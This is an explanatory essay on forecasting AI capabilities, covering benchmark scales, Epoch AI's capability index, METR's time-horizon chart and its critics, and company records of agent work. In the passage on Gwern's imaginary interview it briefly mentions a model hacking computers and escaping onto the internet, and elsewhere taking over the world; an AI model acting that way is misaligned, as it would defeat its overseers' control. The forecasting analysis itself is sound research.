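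For a metric $P(C)$ without a ceiling, the gap between a frontier developer and one whose compute grows more slowly eventually closes if the metric grows more slowly than $\log \log C$, so that $P(C)/\log\log C$ tends to zero. Otherwise the gap persists. (The theorem also requires the metric's growth to settle into a regular pattern.) Suppose the frontier developer's effective compute grows tenfold a year and the other's threefold. After many years, the logarithm of the first is about 2.1 times the logarithm of the second. Taking the logarithm again turns this constant ratio into a constant difference of about 0.74, so a metric that grows like $\log \log C$ ends with a fixed gap. Raising compute from $10^{25}$ to $10^{50}$ operations adds only 0.69 to its double logarithm, so an unbounded metric has to grow very slowly to count as meek.

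The same models can fall on either side of the line. Suppose two developers start with model A's error rate of 10% per step. The frontier developer halves its error rate every year, and the other halves its error rate every two years.

| Years | 50-step score, frontier | 50-step score, fixed budget | 50% horizon, frontier | 50% horizon, fixed budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 73% | 28% | 111 steps | 27 steps |
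| 10 | 99.5% | 86% | 7,100 steps | 221 steps |
| 20 | almost 100% | 99.5% | 7.3 million steps | 7,100 steps |

The frontier developer's lead in percentage scores widens to 45 points and then shrinks to less than one. Measured by horizon, its lead grows from a factor of 4 after four years to about 1,000 after 20.

#### How this can reverse a policy

Suppose a government is considering export controls on AI chips, and the fixed-budget developer is in the rival country. If the government is worried about a capability that becomes harmful once a model passes a fixed threshold, such as guiding a novice through a dangerous laboratory procedure, the relevant metric is bounded. The rival will still reach that threshold, and Fogelson and colleagues conclude that the controls act as a delay. The government might do better to prepare defences against a skill that many people will soon have. For a capability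 with no obvious ceiling, such as the number of targets a cyberattack can reach, the controls could preserve a lasting lead, and the main danger might then be the power of the few companies that hold it.

A delay can still matter a lot. In the table, the fixed-budget developer needs 20 years to reach the 99.5% that the frontier developer reached in ten. The theorem describes what happens in the limit, but governments usually plan for much less than 20 years. Fogelson and colleagues warn that even on a meek metric, the gap can widen for a long time before it closes. Their result also depends on the fixed-budget developer sharing in general progress. If the leading companies keep their best algorithms secret, catching up could take much longer. The result also does not apply to winner-takes-all contests, where a tiny advantage may be enough to win.

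Any cheap smartphone can now beat the world chess champion, so cheap machines have caught up with expensive ones if the metric is success against humans. Another metric is Bradley–Terry strength, which determines the players' odds of winning and whose logarithm is the Elo rating. That strength may have no ceiling, so a bigger computer could keep increasing its lead over a smaller one. This lead is what matters in a computer chess tournament, but it makes no difference to someone who only wants a machine that can beat their friends.

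### Why equal points need not be equal gains

Equal distances on a chart's vertical axis may not represent equal amounts of progress, though people often read them that way. Some forecasters call this the Y-axis problem. Suppose that 100 of the 200 tasks in Labhand, the invented benchmark, require installing an outdated software package, and only six require spotting a badly designed experiment. Learning to install the package could raise a model's score by 50 points and learning to spot bad experiments by only 3, even though the second skill may well do more than the first to bring automated research closer.

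Benchmark scores are usually good enough to rank models. A model that scores 60% on Labhand is probably better at such work than one that scores 40%, but the scores don't show that it is one and a half times as good, or that going from 40% to 60% is the same improvement as going from 60% to 80%. Judging whether progress is speeding up or slowing down means comparing the sizes of gains, which requires more than a ranking. The yearly gains for the four models are as follows.

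| Scale | A to B | B to C | C to D | Apparent trend |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steps right | 5 points | 3 points | 1 point | Slowing down |
| 50% horizon | 7 steps | 21 steps | 35 steps | Speeding up |
| Doublings of the horizon | 1.0 | 1.3 | 1.0 | Roughly steady |

All three scales rank the models in the same order, so the ranking alone can't settle whether AI progress is accelerating. The answer depends on which gains are counted as equal.

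### How a capability index joins benchmarks

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, developed the method behind Epoch AI's capability index, with funding from Google DeepMind. The method assumes that

$$\text{score}(m, b) = \sigma\big(\alpha_b (C_m - D_b)\big), \quad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-x}}$$

where $C_m$ is the capability of model $m$, $D_b$ is the difficulty of benchmark $b$, and $\alpha_b$ is how sharply the benchmark separates strong models from weak ones. The function $\sigma$ is an S-shaped curve from 0% to 100%. A model whose capability equals the difficulty scores 50%.

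Ho and colleagues estimate GPT-4's capability at 1.60, GPT-4.5's at 2.09 and GPT-5's at 2.65. For an invented benchmark with a difficulty of 2 and a slope of 4, the formula therefore predicts scores of 17%, 59% and 93%. The fitting procedure works in reverse, starting with 1,324 known scores for 179 models and 38 benchmarks and searching for the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that best reproduce them. Two models with no benchmark in common can still be compared if other models' scores link their benchmarks.

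The benchmark scores don't determine the scale's zero or unit. Adding 10 to every capability and every difficulty leaves all the predictions unchanged, and so does doubling them all while halving the slopes. Ho and colleagues therefore chose one benchmark, WinoGrande, a test of common-sense reasoning, and set its difficulty to 0 and its slope to 1. An increase of one unit in capability then multiplies the odds of a correct answer on WinoGrande by about 2.7. The published Epoch Capabilities Index uses different numbers for the same kind of scale. The zero and the unit are conventions, as they are for degrees Celsius, so it makes no sense to say that a model with twice the score is twice as capable.

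#### The forecast for 2028

On this scale, the leading models improved by 0.55 units a year (95% confidence interval 0.45 to 0.67), about the distance from GPT-4.5 to GPT-5. Extending the line gives a score of around 4.4 in October 2028. Since few people have any idea what 4.4 means, Ho and colleagues translated scores into METR's time horizons, using the models that had both. Their fitted formula, which appears to give minutes, is

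$$\text{time horizon} = e^{3.69\, C_m - 4.58}$$

They estimated a horizon of 17 weeks, with an interval of 2.6 to 30 weeks. These seem to be weeks of 168 hours, because the formula gives about 1,900 hours for a score of 4.4 and 2,800 for the 4.5 mentioned in an appendix. METR measures human working time, so 17 weeks of 168 hours would be well over a year of work at 40 hours a week.

Translating scores into horizons also magnifies small differences. The interval for yearly progress runs from 0.45 to 0.67 units, and after three years its two ends lead to horizons that differ by a factor of 11. The main forecast uses data from 2023 onwards. When Ho and colleagues included sparser results going back to 2019, yearly progress fell to 0.42 units and the 2028 score to about 3.8. By the same formula, the horizon would then be about one-thirteenth as long as it is with a score of 4.5.

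Ho and colleagues showed that a straight-line forecast on the index made in September 2024 would have been slightly too low for the following year, probably because of reasoning models. They chose that date as the worst case. They also searched the data for a change in slope and found that progress had sped up by a factor of 1.95 in April 2024, but the same search produced false alarms in 38% of simulations with no acceleration.

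#### What the index cannot settle

On the S-shaped curve, going from 88% to 98% on a benchmark represents almost five times as much new capability as going from 50% to 60%. Ho and colleagues also tried a straight line that stops at 0% and 100%, on which the two gains are equal. It fitted the scores about as well, so the data are not enough to determine which is right. The choice matters less when a model also has mid-range scores on harder tests, because the two curves are similar in that range. But a claim about a modest acceleration could easily depend on which curve is used.

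A single number also hides differences between models. Claude models did better than the index predicted on a coding benchmark and worse on GeoBench, which tests models on images, while Gemini models did better than predicted on GeoBench. If evaluators add more coding tests, a company that specialises in coding will rise on the index without any change in its models. Splitting one benchmark into two similar halves would roughly double its weight. Randomly leaving out some benchmarks made little difference (the yearly gain stayed between 0.43 and 0.64 in 95% of trials), but this check can't detect a bias that nearly all benchmarks share, such as their focus on work that is easy to check.

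The index sometimes conflicts with people's impressions as well. It puts the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 at about 1.0 unit and the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4 at about 0.6, although many people found the later step less impressive. Ho and colleagues suggest that the many releases in between made it feel smaller, or that the estimate for GPT-3 is unreliable. A third possibility, which no benchmark data could rule out, is that a unit of benchmark capability was worth less to those users in 2025 than in 2023.

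The index also has no upper limit, although every score that goes into it does. Scores on the index rise roughly with the logarithm of training compute, which makes it a mighty metric, as Fogelson and colleagues point out. A developer with a fixed budget could therefore catch up on each of the 38 benchmarks and still fall further behind on the index.

### What makes a scale suitable

A forecaster can turn any rising series into a straight line by changing the scale, so a straight line through past progress is not enough reason to choose a scale. For example, one could define a model's score as the release date of the first model that was at least as good. The best score would then rise by exactly one year per year, but the chart would not show what any future model could do.

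If progress follows a straight line for many years on a simple, standard scale, such as a logarithmic one, extending the line is a reasonable way to forecast the next point on that scale. But the straight line is not evidence that the units measure anything worth having, which depends on what the forecaster, or whoever will use the forecast, wants from the technology.

Fogelson and colleagues describe two software engineers who use AI to write code. One checks the work every few hours and wants fewer mistakes in each batch. That benefit is limited because no batch can be more than 100% correct. The other wants to hand over the longest possible project with a tolerable risk of failure, and keeps benefiting as that length grows. Both could use the same model and honestly disagree about whether last year's improvement was large.

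The best scale for extrapolating may differ from the one people care about. Schaeffer and colleagues recommend continuous metrics for forecasting, while Wei insists on measuring the exact answers users need. A forecaster can use both by extrapolating the error rate, converting it into the chance of finishing a useful task, and adding uncertainty for the conversion.

Choosing a metric also means choosing a required success rate. Model D completes 69-step tasks half the time, but an employer who needs 99% reliability can trust it only with one-step tasks. If the trend continued, a model would reach 99% on 69-step tasks about five and a half years after Model D.

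## The time horizon chart and its critics

METR's chart uses the same kind of horizon as the four-model example but measures it in human working time instead of steps. Many forecasts depend on it, and it supplied nearly three quarters of the quantitative results in Costa's audit.

### How METR builds the chart

METR first collects tasks and finds out how long they take people. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa et al., 2025) introduced the chart with 170 tasks from three sets. SWAA has 66 single steps of software work that each take a person between one and 30 seconds. HCAST supplied 97 software, machine learning and cybersecurity problems that take from about a minute to 30 hours. RE-Bench supplied seven open-ended machine learning research problems that each take an expert about eight hours.

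For most tasks, METR pays skilled professionals to attempt them and takes the geometric mean of the successful times. If three people finish in one, two and four hours, the geometric mean is two hours. The testers get the same instructions and tools as the AI systems and have never seen the project. A two-hour task in METR's data is therefore one that a new employee or a freelancer could do in two hours. Someone who already knew the project would usually be faster.

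Each model attempts every task six times, using software that gives it tools. METR then fits a curve to the results:

$$p = \sigma\big(\beta(\log_2 h - \log_2 t)\big)$$

Here $p$ is the model's chance of completing a task that takes people time $t$, $h$ is its 50% horizon, and $\beta$ measures how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The function $\sigma$ is the same S-shaped curve that Epoch AI's capability index uses. A model with a two-hour horizon and a $\beta$ of 0.6 would complete 77% of 30-minute tasks and 23% of eight-hour tasks, and its 80% horizon would be about 24 minutes.

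Because the curve has only two parameters, METR can't fit its top and bottom separately. A model's 80% horizon can therefore get shorter when the model improves at long tasks it usually fails, as METR (2026) explains in a note on the metric's limitations. In the same note, METR describes the 80% horizon as "kind of an afterthought/robustness check". METR does not publish a 99% horizon, which would require many more very short tasks and could change a lot if a few tasks were broken.

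A model's chance of success can vary widely among tasks of the same length, so a two-hour horizon does not mean an even chance at every two-hour task. GPT-5 had a horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes. Of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always completed about a third, always failed about a third, and had mixed results on the rest.

METR selects the models that were at the frontier when they came out and fits a straight line to the logarithm of their time horizons against their release dates. The slope of this line gives the doubling time.

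### The 2025 line and the models that followed

Kwa and colleagues argued that their forecast, which extrapolated the seven-month doubling time, would hold up despite large errors in the measured horizons. If every horizon were ten times too long, the true line would be 3.3 doublings lower, which would delay any forecast date by about two years. This argument holds only if horizons are off by the same factor for old and new models, because an error that grows over time also changes the slope.

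METR chose to measure task length because AI agents often seemed to struggle more with long sequences of actions than with any single step, according to its *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). But it fitted the trend to models that already existed, and it chose an exponential after also trying a straight line and a hyperbola on the same data. The exponential has an $R^2$ of 0.98 (1 would be a perfect fit). That fit is accommodation, because METR chose the curve already knowing the results, so models released after March 2025 are a better test.

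The table below compares four measured horizons with two trend lines that start from Claude 3.7 Sonnet's horizon of 56 minutes in February 2025. One line doubles every seven months. The other doubles every four months, the middle of the range the original study suggested for progress from 2024 onwards. The measured horizons all come from METR and use the original task set.

| Model | Released | Seven-month line | Four-month line | Measured (95% interval) |
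|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | April 2025 | 66 min | 75 min | 94 min (48–165) |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 95 min | 142 min | 138 min (68–281) |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | November 2025 | 134 min | 258 min | 173 min (81–411) |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 136 min | 265 min | 289 min (110–1,268) |

All four models did better than the seven-month line predicted. OpenAI's o3 came out only a month after the paper, and *The latest AI scaling graph*, an essay by Gary Marcus and Ernest Davis, recounts that METR then found AI to be improving even faster than it had reported in March. The predictions for all four models were well within the measurement error, so no single miss shows that the trend had failed. Four misses in the same direction are stronger evidence against the trend than one, but weaker than they would be if the models had not all taken the same test.

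The result for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026 was clearer. On METR's newer task set, the trend that doubles every seven months predicts a horizon of about three hours, and the trend that doubles every four months predicts about seven. METR estimated 12 hours, with an interval of 5 to 66 hours that excludes only the seven-month prediction. Exponential trends have predicted the horizons of new models fairly well, but the seven-month doubling in the 2025 headline was too slow.

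*METR Time Horizons* estimates recent growth at about tenfold a year, up from about threefold before 2024. It predicts a return to slower growth in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning is a sizeable share of compute spending and can no longer grow so much faster than the rest.

#### New tasks in 2026

METR changed the task set twice in 2026. In January it expanded the set to 228 tasks and re-estimated 14 models. The estimated doubling time since 2019 barely changed, from 196 days on the old set to 197 on the new, partly because METR reused the old estimates for GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5. The estimated doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131. Horizon estimates for individual models changed much more, falling 57% for one version of GPT-4 and rising 55% for GPT-5.

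METR thinks the added tasks probably had a slightly different spread of difficulty, and calls this a natural result of updating the set without rigid selection criteria. Nothing suggests that METR picked tasks to make progress look faster, but a forecaster who committed in 2025 to using "METR's time horizon" would have had two doubling times to choose from a year later.

The second change came on 20 November 2026, when Kinniment and colleagues published new results for publicly available models. METR had added more open-ended tasks, as well as tasks that it estimates would take people far longer than those in the original set. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises reporting by MIT Technology Review, says METR found that some capabilities were still improving exponentially. It also says the original chart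 showed horizons doubling every four months, but the 2025 paper reported seven months. Four months is close to the rate since 2023 on the January task set.

### Unrealistic tasks and few testers

Nathan Witkin's *Against the METR graph* is the most detailed attack on the chart. He thinks the chart gives almost no evidence about whether AI will replace knowledge workers. He begins with differences between METR's tasks and real work that METR itself had listed. A program can score every task, no task involves other agents, very few penalize a single mistake, and the environment usually changes only when the model changes it.

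Kwa and colleagues at METR rated their longer tasks on 16 "messiness" factors. No model completed more than 30% of the messier half, and Witkin argues that this should have been the headline result. The figure covers only models available by early 2025, but the complaint is a fair objection to reading a two-hour horizon as two hours of office work. It is a weaker objection to the trend, because METR found similar, though noisier, trends on various subsets of its tasks, and a low success rate can still rise quickly.

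Witkin's second criticism concerns the human times. METR's staff recruited the HCAST testers mainly through their professional networks, and the chart used 286 successful attempts at 97 tasks, or about three per task. Witkin considers this far too few to represent software engineers in general. The small number matters less than how the testers were recruited. If one engineer's time typically differs from the average by a factor of two, the mean of three engineers will typically be off by a factor of about 1.5, but these errors mostly cancel out over 97 tasks. If METR's acquaintances are all unusually fast, adding more tasks won't correct the bias.

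Witkin points out that the testers, who earned $50 to $100 an hour, made more money if they worked slowly. But they could also earn bonuses worth $25 to $150 an hour for finishing quickly and successfully. METR believes its times are probably too long because the testers lacked the context that professionals have in their own jobs. However, it averages only successful attempts, and the people who would have needed longest on a hard task may well have given up, which would make the recorded times for the longest tasks too short. These biases could affect the slope if they differ between short and long tasks, since newer models are measured mostly on long ones.

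Leaked answers could also affect the chart's slope. Witkin identified 35 of the 46 HCAST task families behind the chart. Eleven of them had public solutions, and another ten had public tasks. Models trained later have had more chances to see this material, so memorisation could make progress look faster than it was, though Witkin does not show that it did.

METR's main defence is that it found similar exponential trends in other domains, although the horizons themselves varied widely. In a comment at Transformer, which ran his essay, Witkin answered that those benchmarks have many of the same flaws. People often guessed how long the tasks take humans instead of measuring it, the tasks are similarly unrealistic, and AI companies train their models heavily on all of them. Because the benchmarks share these errors, their agreement can't show that the trend extends to work that nobody can score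 automatically, though it does make it unlikely that the trend is a quirk of METR's particular tasks.

### Whether length measures difficulty

Marcus and Davis admired much of the work behind the chart. They judged from METR's published examples that the problems were diverse, challenging and well made. One problem is to write software that matches payments across time zones and currencies, following a 3,000-word specification. Experts took an average of 23 hours and 37 minutes to write the software. But Marcus and Davis objected to measuring a problem's difficulty by the time an expert needs to solve it, which they called a flawed premise.

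A task can take a long time because it is hard or because it is tedious. Copying out a telephone directory takes days but requires no insight. METR excludes the most obvious cases by requiring that a task can't easily be split into independent pieces, so a thousand one-hour mathematics problems count as one-hour tasks. It also points to evidence that the time a task takes humans strongly predicts whether a model succeeds. The models it tested in early 2025 completed almost all of the shortest tasks and did worse as the tasks got longer.

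The statistician William Fithian tested how regularly difficulty for AI rises with the time a task takes people. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* estimates this relation from the results of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks. The estimate is close to METR's assumption for most task lengths, but between two and 30 minutes, tasks that take people much longer are hardly any more difficult for AI. Going from a three-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold gains.

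This matters for the claim that progress sped up in 2024. On METR's newer tasks, the horizon rose from about five minutes for GPT-4o in May 2024 to about an hour for Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025. It doubled every 2.6 months, but most of that growth was on the flat stretch of the scale, so part of the speed-up may come from the scale. The same explanation does not work for later models. Claude Opus 4.5 reached 320 minutes in November 2025, so the horizon had doubled every 3.7 months since Claude 3.7 Sonnet, on a part of the scale where METR's assumption holds up well.

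Marcus and Davis are therefore right that equal ratios of human time need not be equal steps in difficulty for AI. But Fithian found that the relation between human time and difficulty for AI is not weak or irregular everywhere, which makes their objection less damaging.

### Measurements near the ceiling

The interval for Claude Opus 4.6 covers 3.7 doublings, or about 15 months of progress at a doubling time of four months. It is so wide because METR had too few tasks that the model failed. Lee reports that METR's David Rein warned readers to take the noise in the estimate seriously. In May 2026, METR added a notice to its chart that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the task set it was then using.

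Adding long tasks narrows the confidence interval. When METR increased the number of tasks that take at least eight hours from 14 to 31, the upper bound on Claude Opus 4.5's time horizon fell from 4.4 times the point estimate to 2.3 times. But METR had timed people on only five of those 31 tasks and used estimates of how long the rest take. The narrower interval does not account for the possibility that these estimates are consistently too high or consistently too low.

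The results also become more sensitive to how METR analyses them. In a March 2026 note, METR (2026) describes correcting a statistical mistake, which reduced the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20% and had less effect on earlier ones. A 20% reduction is about a third of a doubling, or about six weeks of progress at the recent rate. If that reduction lowered only the end of a trend line that had risen for three years, the estimated doubling time would lengthen by less than 4%. An error that would mislead someone about what one model can do may therefore hardly affect estimates of the long-run rate.

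A commenter in the online discussion *how to game the metr plot* argued that intervals this wide leave too little data for reliable conclusions. Another participant replied that the logistic is only one of many curves that fit the success rates reasonably well, and that the others also produce exponential growth in horizons. This reply addresses the choice of curve for each model but not the lack of long tasks, which are needed to support any claim that progress changed speed in the last few months.

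### Other curves through the same points

The trend line involves a separate choice of curve. Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, fitted an S-shaped curve to the horizons of 15 leading models, the last of them GPT-5.1-Codex-Max:

$$h = \gamma\, \sigma(\delta_1 d + \delta_2)$$

Here $d$ is the release date and $\gamma$ is the ceiling. Such a curve grows faster until its inflection point, then slows. Their fit put the inflection at 6 June 2025, eight months before they published, and they concluded that a plateau was at least plausible.

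The curve fitted by Ge and colleagues had an average squared error of 27, compared with 340 for METR's exponential. This is weak evidence that their curve is better because, as they acknowledge, the two curves were fitted on different scales. Ge and colleagues minimised errors in minutes, while METR fitted the logarithms of the horizons. When errors are measured in minutes, missing GPT-5's horizon by 20 minutes counts far more than missing GPT-2's by a factor of ten, because GPT-2's horizon was only a few seconds long.

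The S-curve also predicts a ceiling, which is twice its value at the inflection point. METR's estimates on either side of the inflection date were 94 minutes for o3 in April and 109 minutes for Grok 4 in July, so the predicted ceiling is near 200 minutes, a little over three hours. Eleven days after the date on the paper, METR published a result for Claude Opus 4.6 with an interval that starts at five hours, well above that ceiling.

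Ge and colleagues also proposed a more complex version that multiplies two S-curves, one for the underlying language model and one for reasoning. Progress in the language model slows after November 2024 and progress in reasoning slows after June 2026, so growth would fade without a new breakthrough. METR's November update found no general slowdown, but five months is too short to reject this version. Ge and colleagues said continued exponential growth was also plausible, and that they wanted to show how fragile the exponential forecast was.

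*(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* fits four reasonable growth models to the January 2026 data and finds that they fit the past equally well but give very different forecasts. METR rejects the S-curve because horizons have shown no sign of slowing, and because small changes in early data can produce very different ceilings. The second reason is a good reason to distrust any particular ceiling, but it also means that the early data could not have ruled out a ceiling. The best evidence for the exponential is that new AI models kept landing near or above it.

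### What OpenAI and Google record

In 2026, AI companies began publishing records of the work their own researchers hand to AI agents. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), a November update to a September report with the same main title, estimates that agents completed 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks on their own in October, up from 23% in March. For four-to-eight-hour tasks, the rate rose from 13% to 35%.

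The rate also varied with the kind of work. Agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs, 35% at launching them, and 25% at writing code for systems that serve models to users. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* adds 69% for communication, 58% for analysis and 43% for building research infrastructure.

In OpenAI's September report, an AI classifier judged whether agents had succeeded and estimated how long a person would have needed. The company left out tasks with uncertain outcomes, which may have removed much of the work that is hardest to check. Over the previous six months, people had intervened at least once in more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks.

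The November figures allow a rough comparison with METR's chart. The following horizons come from treating each range of lengths as one task at the range's midpoint on a logarithmic scale, then drawing METR's curve through the two rates for each month.

| Required success rate | March | October | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 51 minutes | 133 minutes | 5 months |
| 80% | 13 minutes | 16 minutes | 19 months |

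Success rates rose proportionally more for longer tasks, so the curve became flatter and the 80% horizon hardly moved. This calculation is crude because it uses only two data points per month, and both 80% figures lie far outside the range of the data. It still shows that the choice of success rate can determine whether real work seems to follow METR's trend or fall far behind it.

OpenAI's figures may also understate progress. The September report found that researchers were giving agents higher-level and longer tasks over time. If the two-to-four-hour tasks in October were harder than those in March, the agents improved more than the success rates show. METR avoids this problem by giving every model the same tasks.

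According to Naam, Google DeepMind published a similar chart with its Gemini Argon release, but it covers only one period and so can't show a trend. Naam reads it as showing that agents complete tasks about nine minutes long with 80% success.

### Naam's comparison

Naam uses these records to argue that benchmark-based horizons are far too long. He puts OpenAI's 80% horizon in real work at 16 minutes and calculates that the benchmark-based estimate is 33 times as long, or about 8.8 hours. For Google, the benchmark-based estimate is about 6.2 hours, which he calculates is 41 times as long as the horizon in real work.

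Naam estimated both of those from scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, and METR measured neither. He used the rule of thumb that about five points on the index correspond to one doubling of METR's 80% horizon. The longest 80% horizon he cites from METR's own chart is four hours, for Claude Mythos Preview. His factors therefore include both the gap between tests and real work and any error in extending the rule to newer models. The 80% horizon is also the weaker of METR's two figures. *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* calls these horizons "an order of magnitude off", and if they are too long by that much, the error would account for a good part of the gap.

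Naam adjusted OpenAI's figure upwards to allow for researchers who give agents ambiguous or impossible tasks and for faults in the agents' tools. This narrows the gap, which weakens his own argument. The size of the adjustment is uncertain, but it is unlikely to change the conclusion. In the rough calculation above, if 10% of the tasks were impossible, the October horizon for the remaining tasks would be 26 minutes instead of 16, and the benchmark-based estimate would still be 20 times as long.

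A bigger problem is that the two measures may count different people's working time. METR's times come from people who are new to a project, and Naam notes that an expert in the field could be up to ten times as fast. If OpenAI's classifier estimates how long its own researchers would need, the same task might count as five hours on METR's scale and 30 minutes on OpenAI's. Correcting for the full factor of ten would shrink the gaps to factors of 3.3 and 4.1, which are seven or eight months of progress at a four-month doubling time. OpenAI says only that it estimates the time "a human" would take, so outsiders can't tell how much of this correction applies.

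The measures also differ in what counts as success. An agent in METR's test has a complete description of the task and a program that checks the result. An agent at OpenAI may receive a vague request and fail because a researcher changed direction halfway through. Such failures are relevant to predicting how much research AI can take over, but they are partly noise when measuring how capable the model is.

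Naam's factors are therefore a poor estimate of how wrong METR's chart is, but there is good evidence for a substantial gap. According to Newsroom America, OpenAI reported that its models do worse on tasks from employees than on the more verifiable tasks in METR's original set. If the gap stayed at 33-fold, it would delay a forecast by about five doublings, or 20 months at the recent rate. Naam thinks the delay will be longer because the gap is growing, and he points out that OpenAI's 80% horizon grew much more slowly than METR's trend from June to October. The table above supports this at 80% but not at 50%, where the horizon on real work fell only slightly behind.

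Anthropic has not published comparable records, and it removed most of the key evidence from METR's study of the company, so the comparison leaves out one of the leading developers.

### Tasks that depend on judgement

In its November update, METR also tested models on some of the work that its chart leaves out. In one task, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's researchers scored them and considered none useful. In another, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

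METR rated recent models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" at designing evaluations, up from "clearly below the bar" for models a year earlier. The bar must be lower than being useful to METR, since none of the designs were useful to it.

These tasks are closer to the target capability than most of METR's earlier ones, because automating AI research requires deciding what is worth measuring. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist who studies AI evaluation, welcomed the move towards more creative tests and was not surprised that models fell short on them. But a change in grade has no doubling time, so forecasters can't use it to project a date as they would with a time horizon. The graders also work at the organisation that designed the test. Matt Putz, one of the update's contributors, expects trends on hard-to-verify tasks to remain difficult to establish.

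## Weighing qualitative claims against benchmark scores

METR's "borderline above the bar" is a qualitative capability claim, a statement about what a system can do that is based on judgement or examples rather than a measured score. The target capability in a forecast is usually qualitative too. People want to know when an AI will be able to run a research project or break into a bank's computers, and hardly anyone cares for its own sake when a score will reach 90%. Forecasters still often treat qualitative claims as second best because nobody can fit a line to them.

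### Perplexity and Gwern's complaint

Perplexity is a standard measure of how well a language model predicts text. If the model gives probabilities $p_1, \dots, p_N$ to the $N$ words that actually come next, then

$$\text{perplexity} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \ln p_i\right)$$

For example, a model that gives three correct words probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8 has a perplexity of 4 (lower is better). On average, its uncertainty equals that of a choice among four equally likely words.

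OpenAI released the language models GPT-2 in 2019 and GPT-3 in 2020. Perplexity on the Penn Treebank, a collection of newspaper text, fell from about 35.8 with GPT-2 to about 20.5 with GPT-3, so the typical probability of the correct word rose from 2.8% to 4.9%. In the online discussion of the 2021 debate, one participant plotted progress on this test and found that GPT-3 was only a year or two ahead of the earlier trend. He suggested that the model had impressed people so much partly because OpenAI was good at marketing, though he soon withdrew the word "marketing".

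Gwern, a pseudonymous writer on AI, replied that GPT-3's impact had nothing to do with its perplexity. People were astonished by the range of things it could do, such as picking up a new task from a few examples in the prompt, and nothing in the perplexity trend line had indicated when that would happen. Gwern wrote an imaginary interview with a forecaster who uses perplexity, has no idea how to answer the questions, and offers each time to extend the line. The interviewer asks at what level a model could hack computers and escape onto the internet, when models will solve Winograd schemas (puzzles about what a pronoun refers to), and how much money the next small improvement is worth.

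The imaginary forecaster also admits that people chose the metric afterwards, from thousands of candidates, because it had worked. This retrospective selection is a separate problem from Gwern's main objection, which would apply equally to a metric chosen in advance. Gwern was more willing to accept trend lines for Go because an Elo rating measures winning, which is a Go program's purpose; there is no equivalent rating for taking over the world.

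Yudkowsky agreed. He had found GPT-2 shocking, and GPT-3 had added to the shock, but he did not know how to discuss that with someone who saw only a smooth line. In effect he was asking whether any metric had captured the change. His best description was that GPT-3 had started to be useful through prompting, without retraining, and he conceded that such statements are no good for betting.

A metric for this existed by the time people were impressed. In its GPT-3 paper, OpenAI plotted accuracy with and without examples in the prompt, and the benefit of the examples grew with model size. Anyone could have measured the same gap on GPT-2 and extrapolated. But before GPT-3 there was little reason to single out that gap from hundreds of others, which supports Yudkowsky's remark that the right milestone is much harder to find in advance than in hindsight.

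### Christiano's demand for a concrete ability

Christiano thought the critics' descriptions were too vague to be proved wrong. He said he did not know what "good meta-learning" meant, and he expected people to apply the word "causality" to ordinary quantitative improvements, at whatever level they liked. If someone named one concrete ability, or ten, he would forecast them. He was happy for critics to reject money and benchmarks as measures if they proposed alternatives. He thought the sudden spikes on Gwern's list looked like measurement artefacts, much as Schaeffer and colleagues later argued about emergent abilities.

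The participant who had plotted perplexity found it a little suspicious that the jumps were always in things nobody could measure. He pointed to a study of a Google chatbot in which people's ratings of how sensible and specific its replies were improved almost linearly as perplexity fell.

Yudkowsky offered one concrete guess, that GPT-3 must already contain enough understanding to translate between Chinese and English like a native speaker if developers found the right way to train it. He would not say when they would find it. Christiano did not find the idea surprising, and asked for examples of mediocre translations that the better system would fix. A judge who reads both languages could use 50 such sentences to test the guess, but it would still need a date by which the system should succeed.

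Christiano's own forecasts were not always easier to score. He expected that making models larger, with known techniques and "nothing clever", would steadily improve their theorem-proving and other skills, but not bring them to human level within five years. That period ended in late 2026, at about the time an Anthropic mathematician working with the company's model Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis. By then AI was proving theorems that no human had proved. Whether this refutes the forecast depends on whether the reinforcement learning behind reasoning models counts as clever, and reasonable people could disagree about that.

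Christiano's demand is the right rule for a forecast, but a qualitative report can be evidence even if it is too vague to bet on. In 2020, some people noticed that GPT-3 could learn from its prompt. This ability was important, and researchers used those early impressions to decide what to measure next.

### How each kind of report misleads

The weakest qualitative evidence is often the most vivid. Abhishek Saha, a mathematician in London, spent a day using GPT-5.5 Pro on routine work that would once have taken weeks. According to The Decoder's *AI keeps cracking unsolved math problems, and mathematicians have mixed feelings*, he judged that in his field the best models were at least as good as "a solid and indefatigable PhD student". Unlike most benchmark scores, impressions like this come from real work, but users choose tasks they expect the model to handle and remember the striking results.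 Timothy Gowers, a Fields Medal winner, described two occasions when a model solved, on its first attempt, a problem he had already spent considerable time on. His reports are more informative than general enthusiasm because he knew how hard the problems were, but a forecaster would still want to know how many other problems he had given to models.

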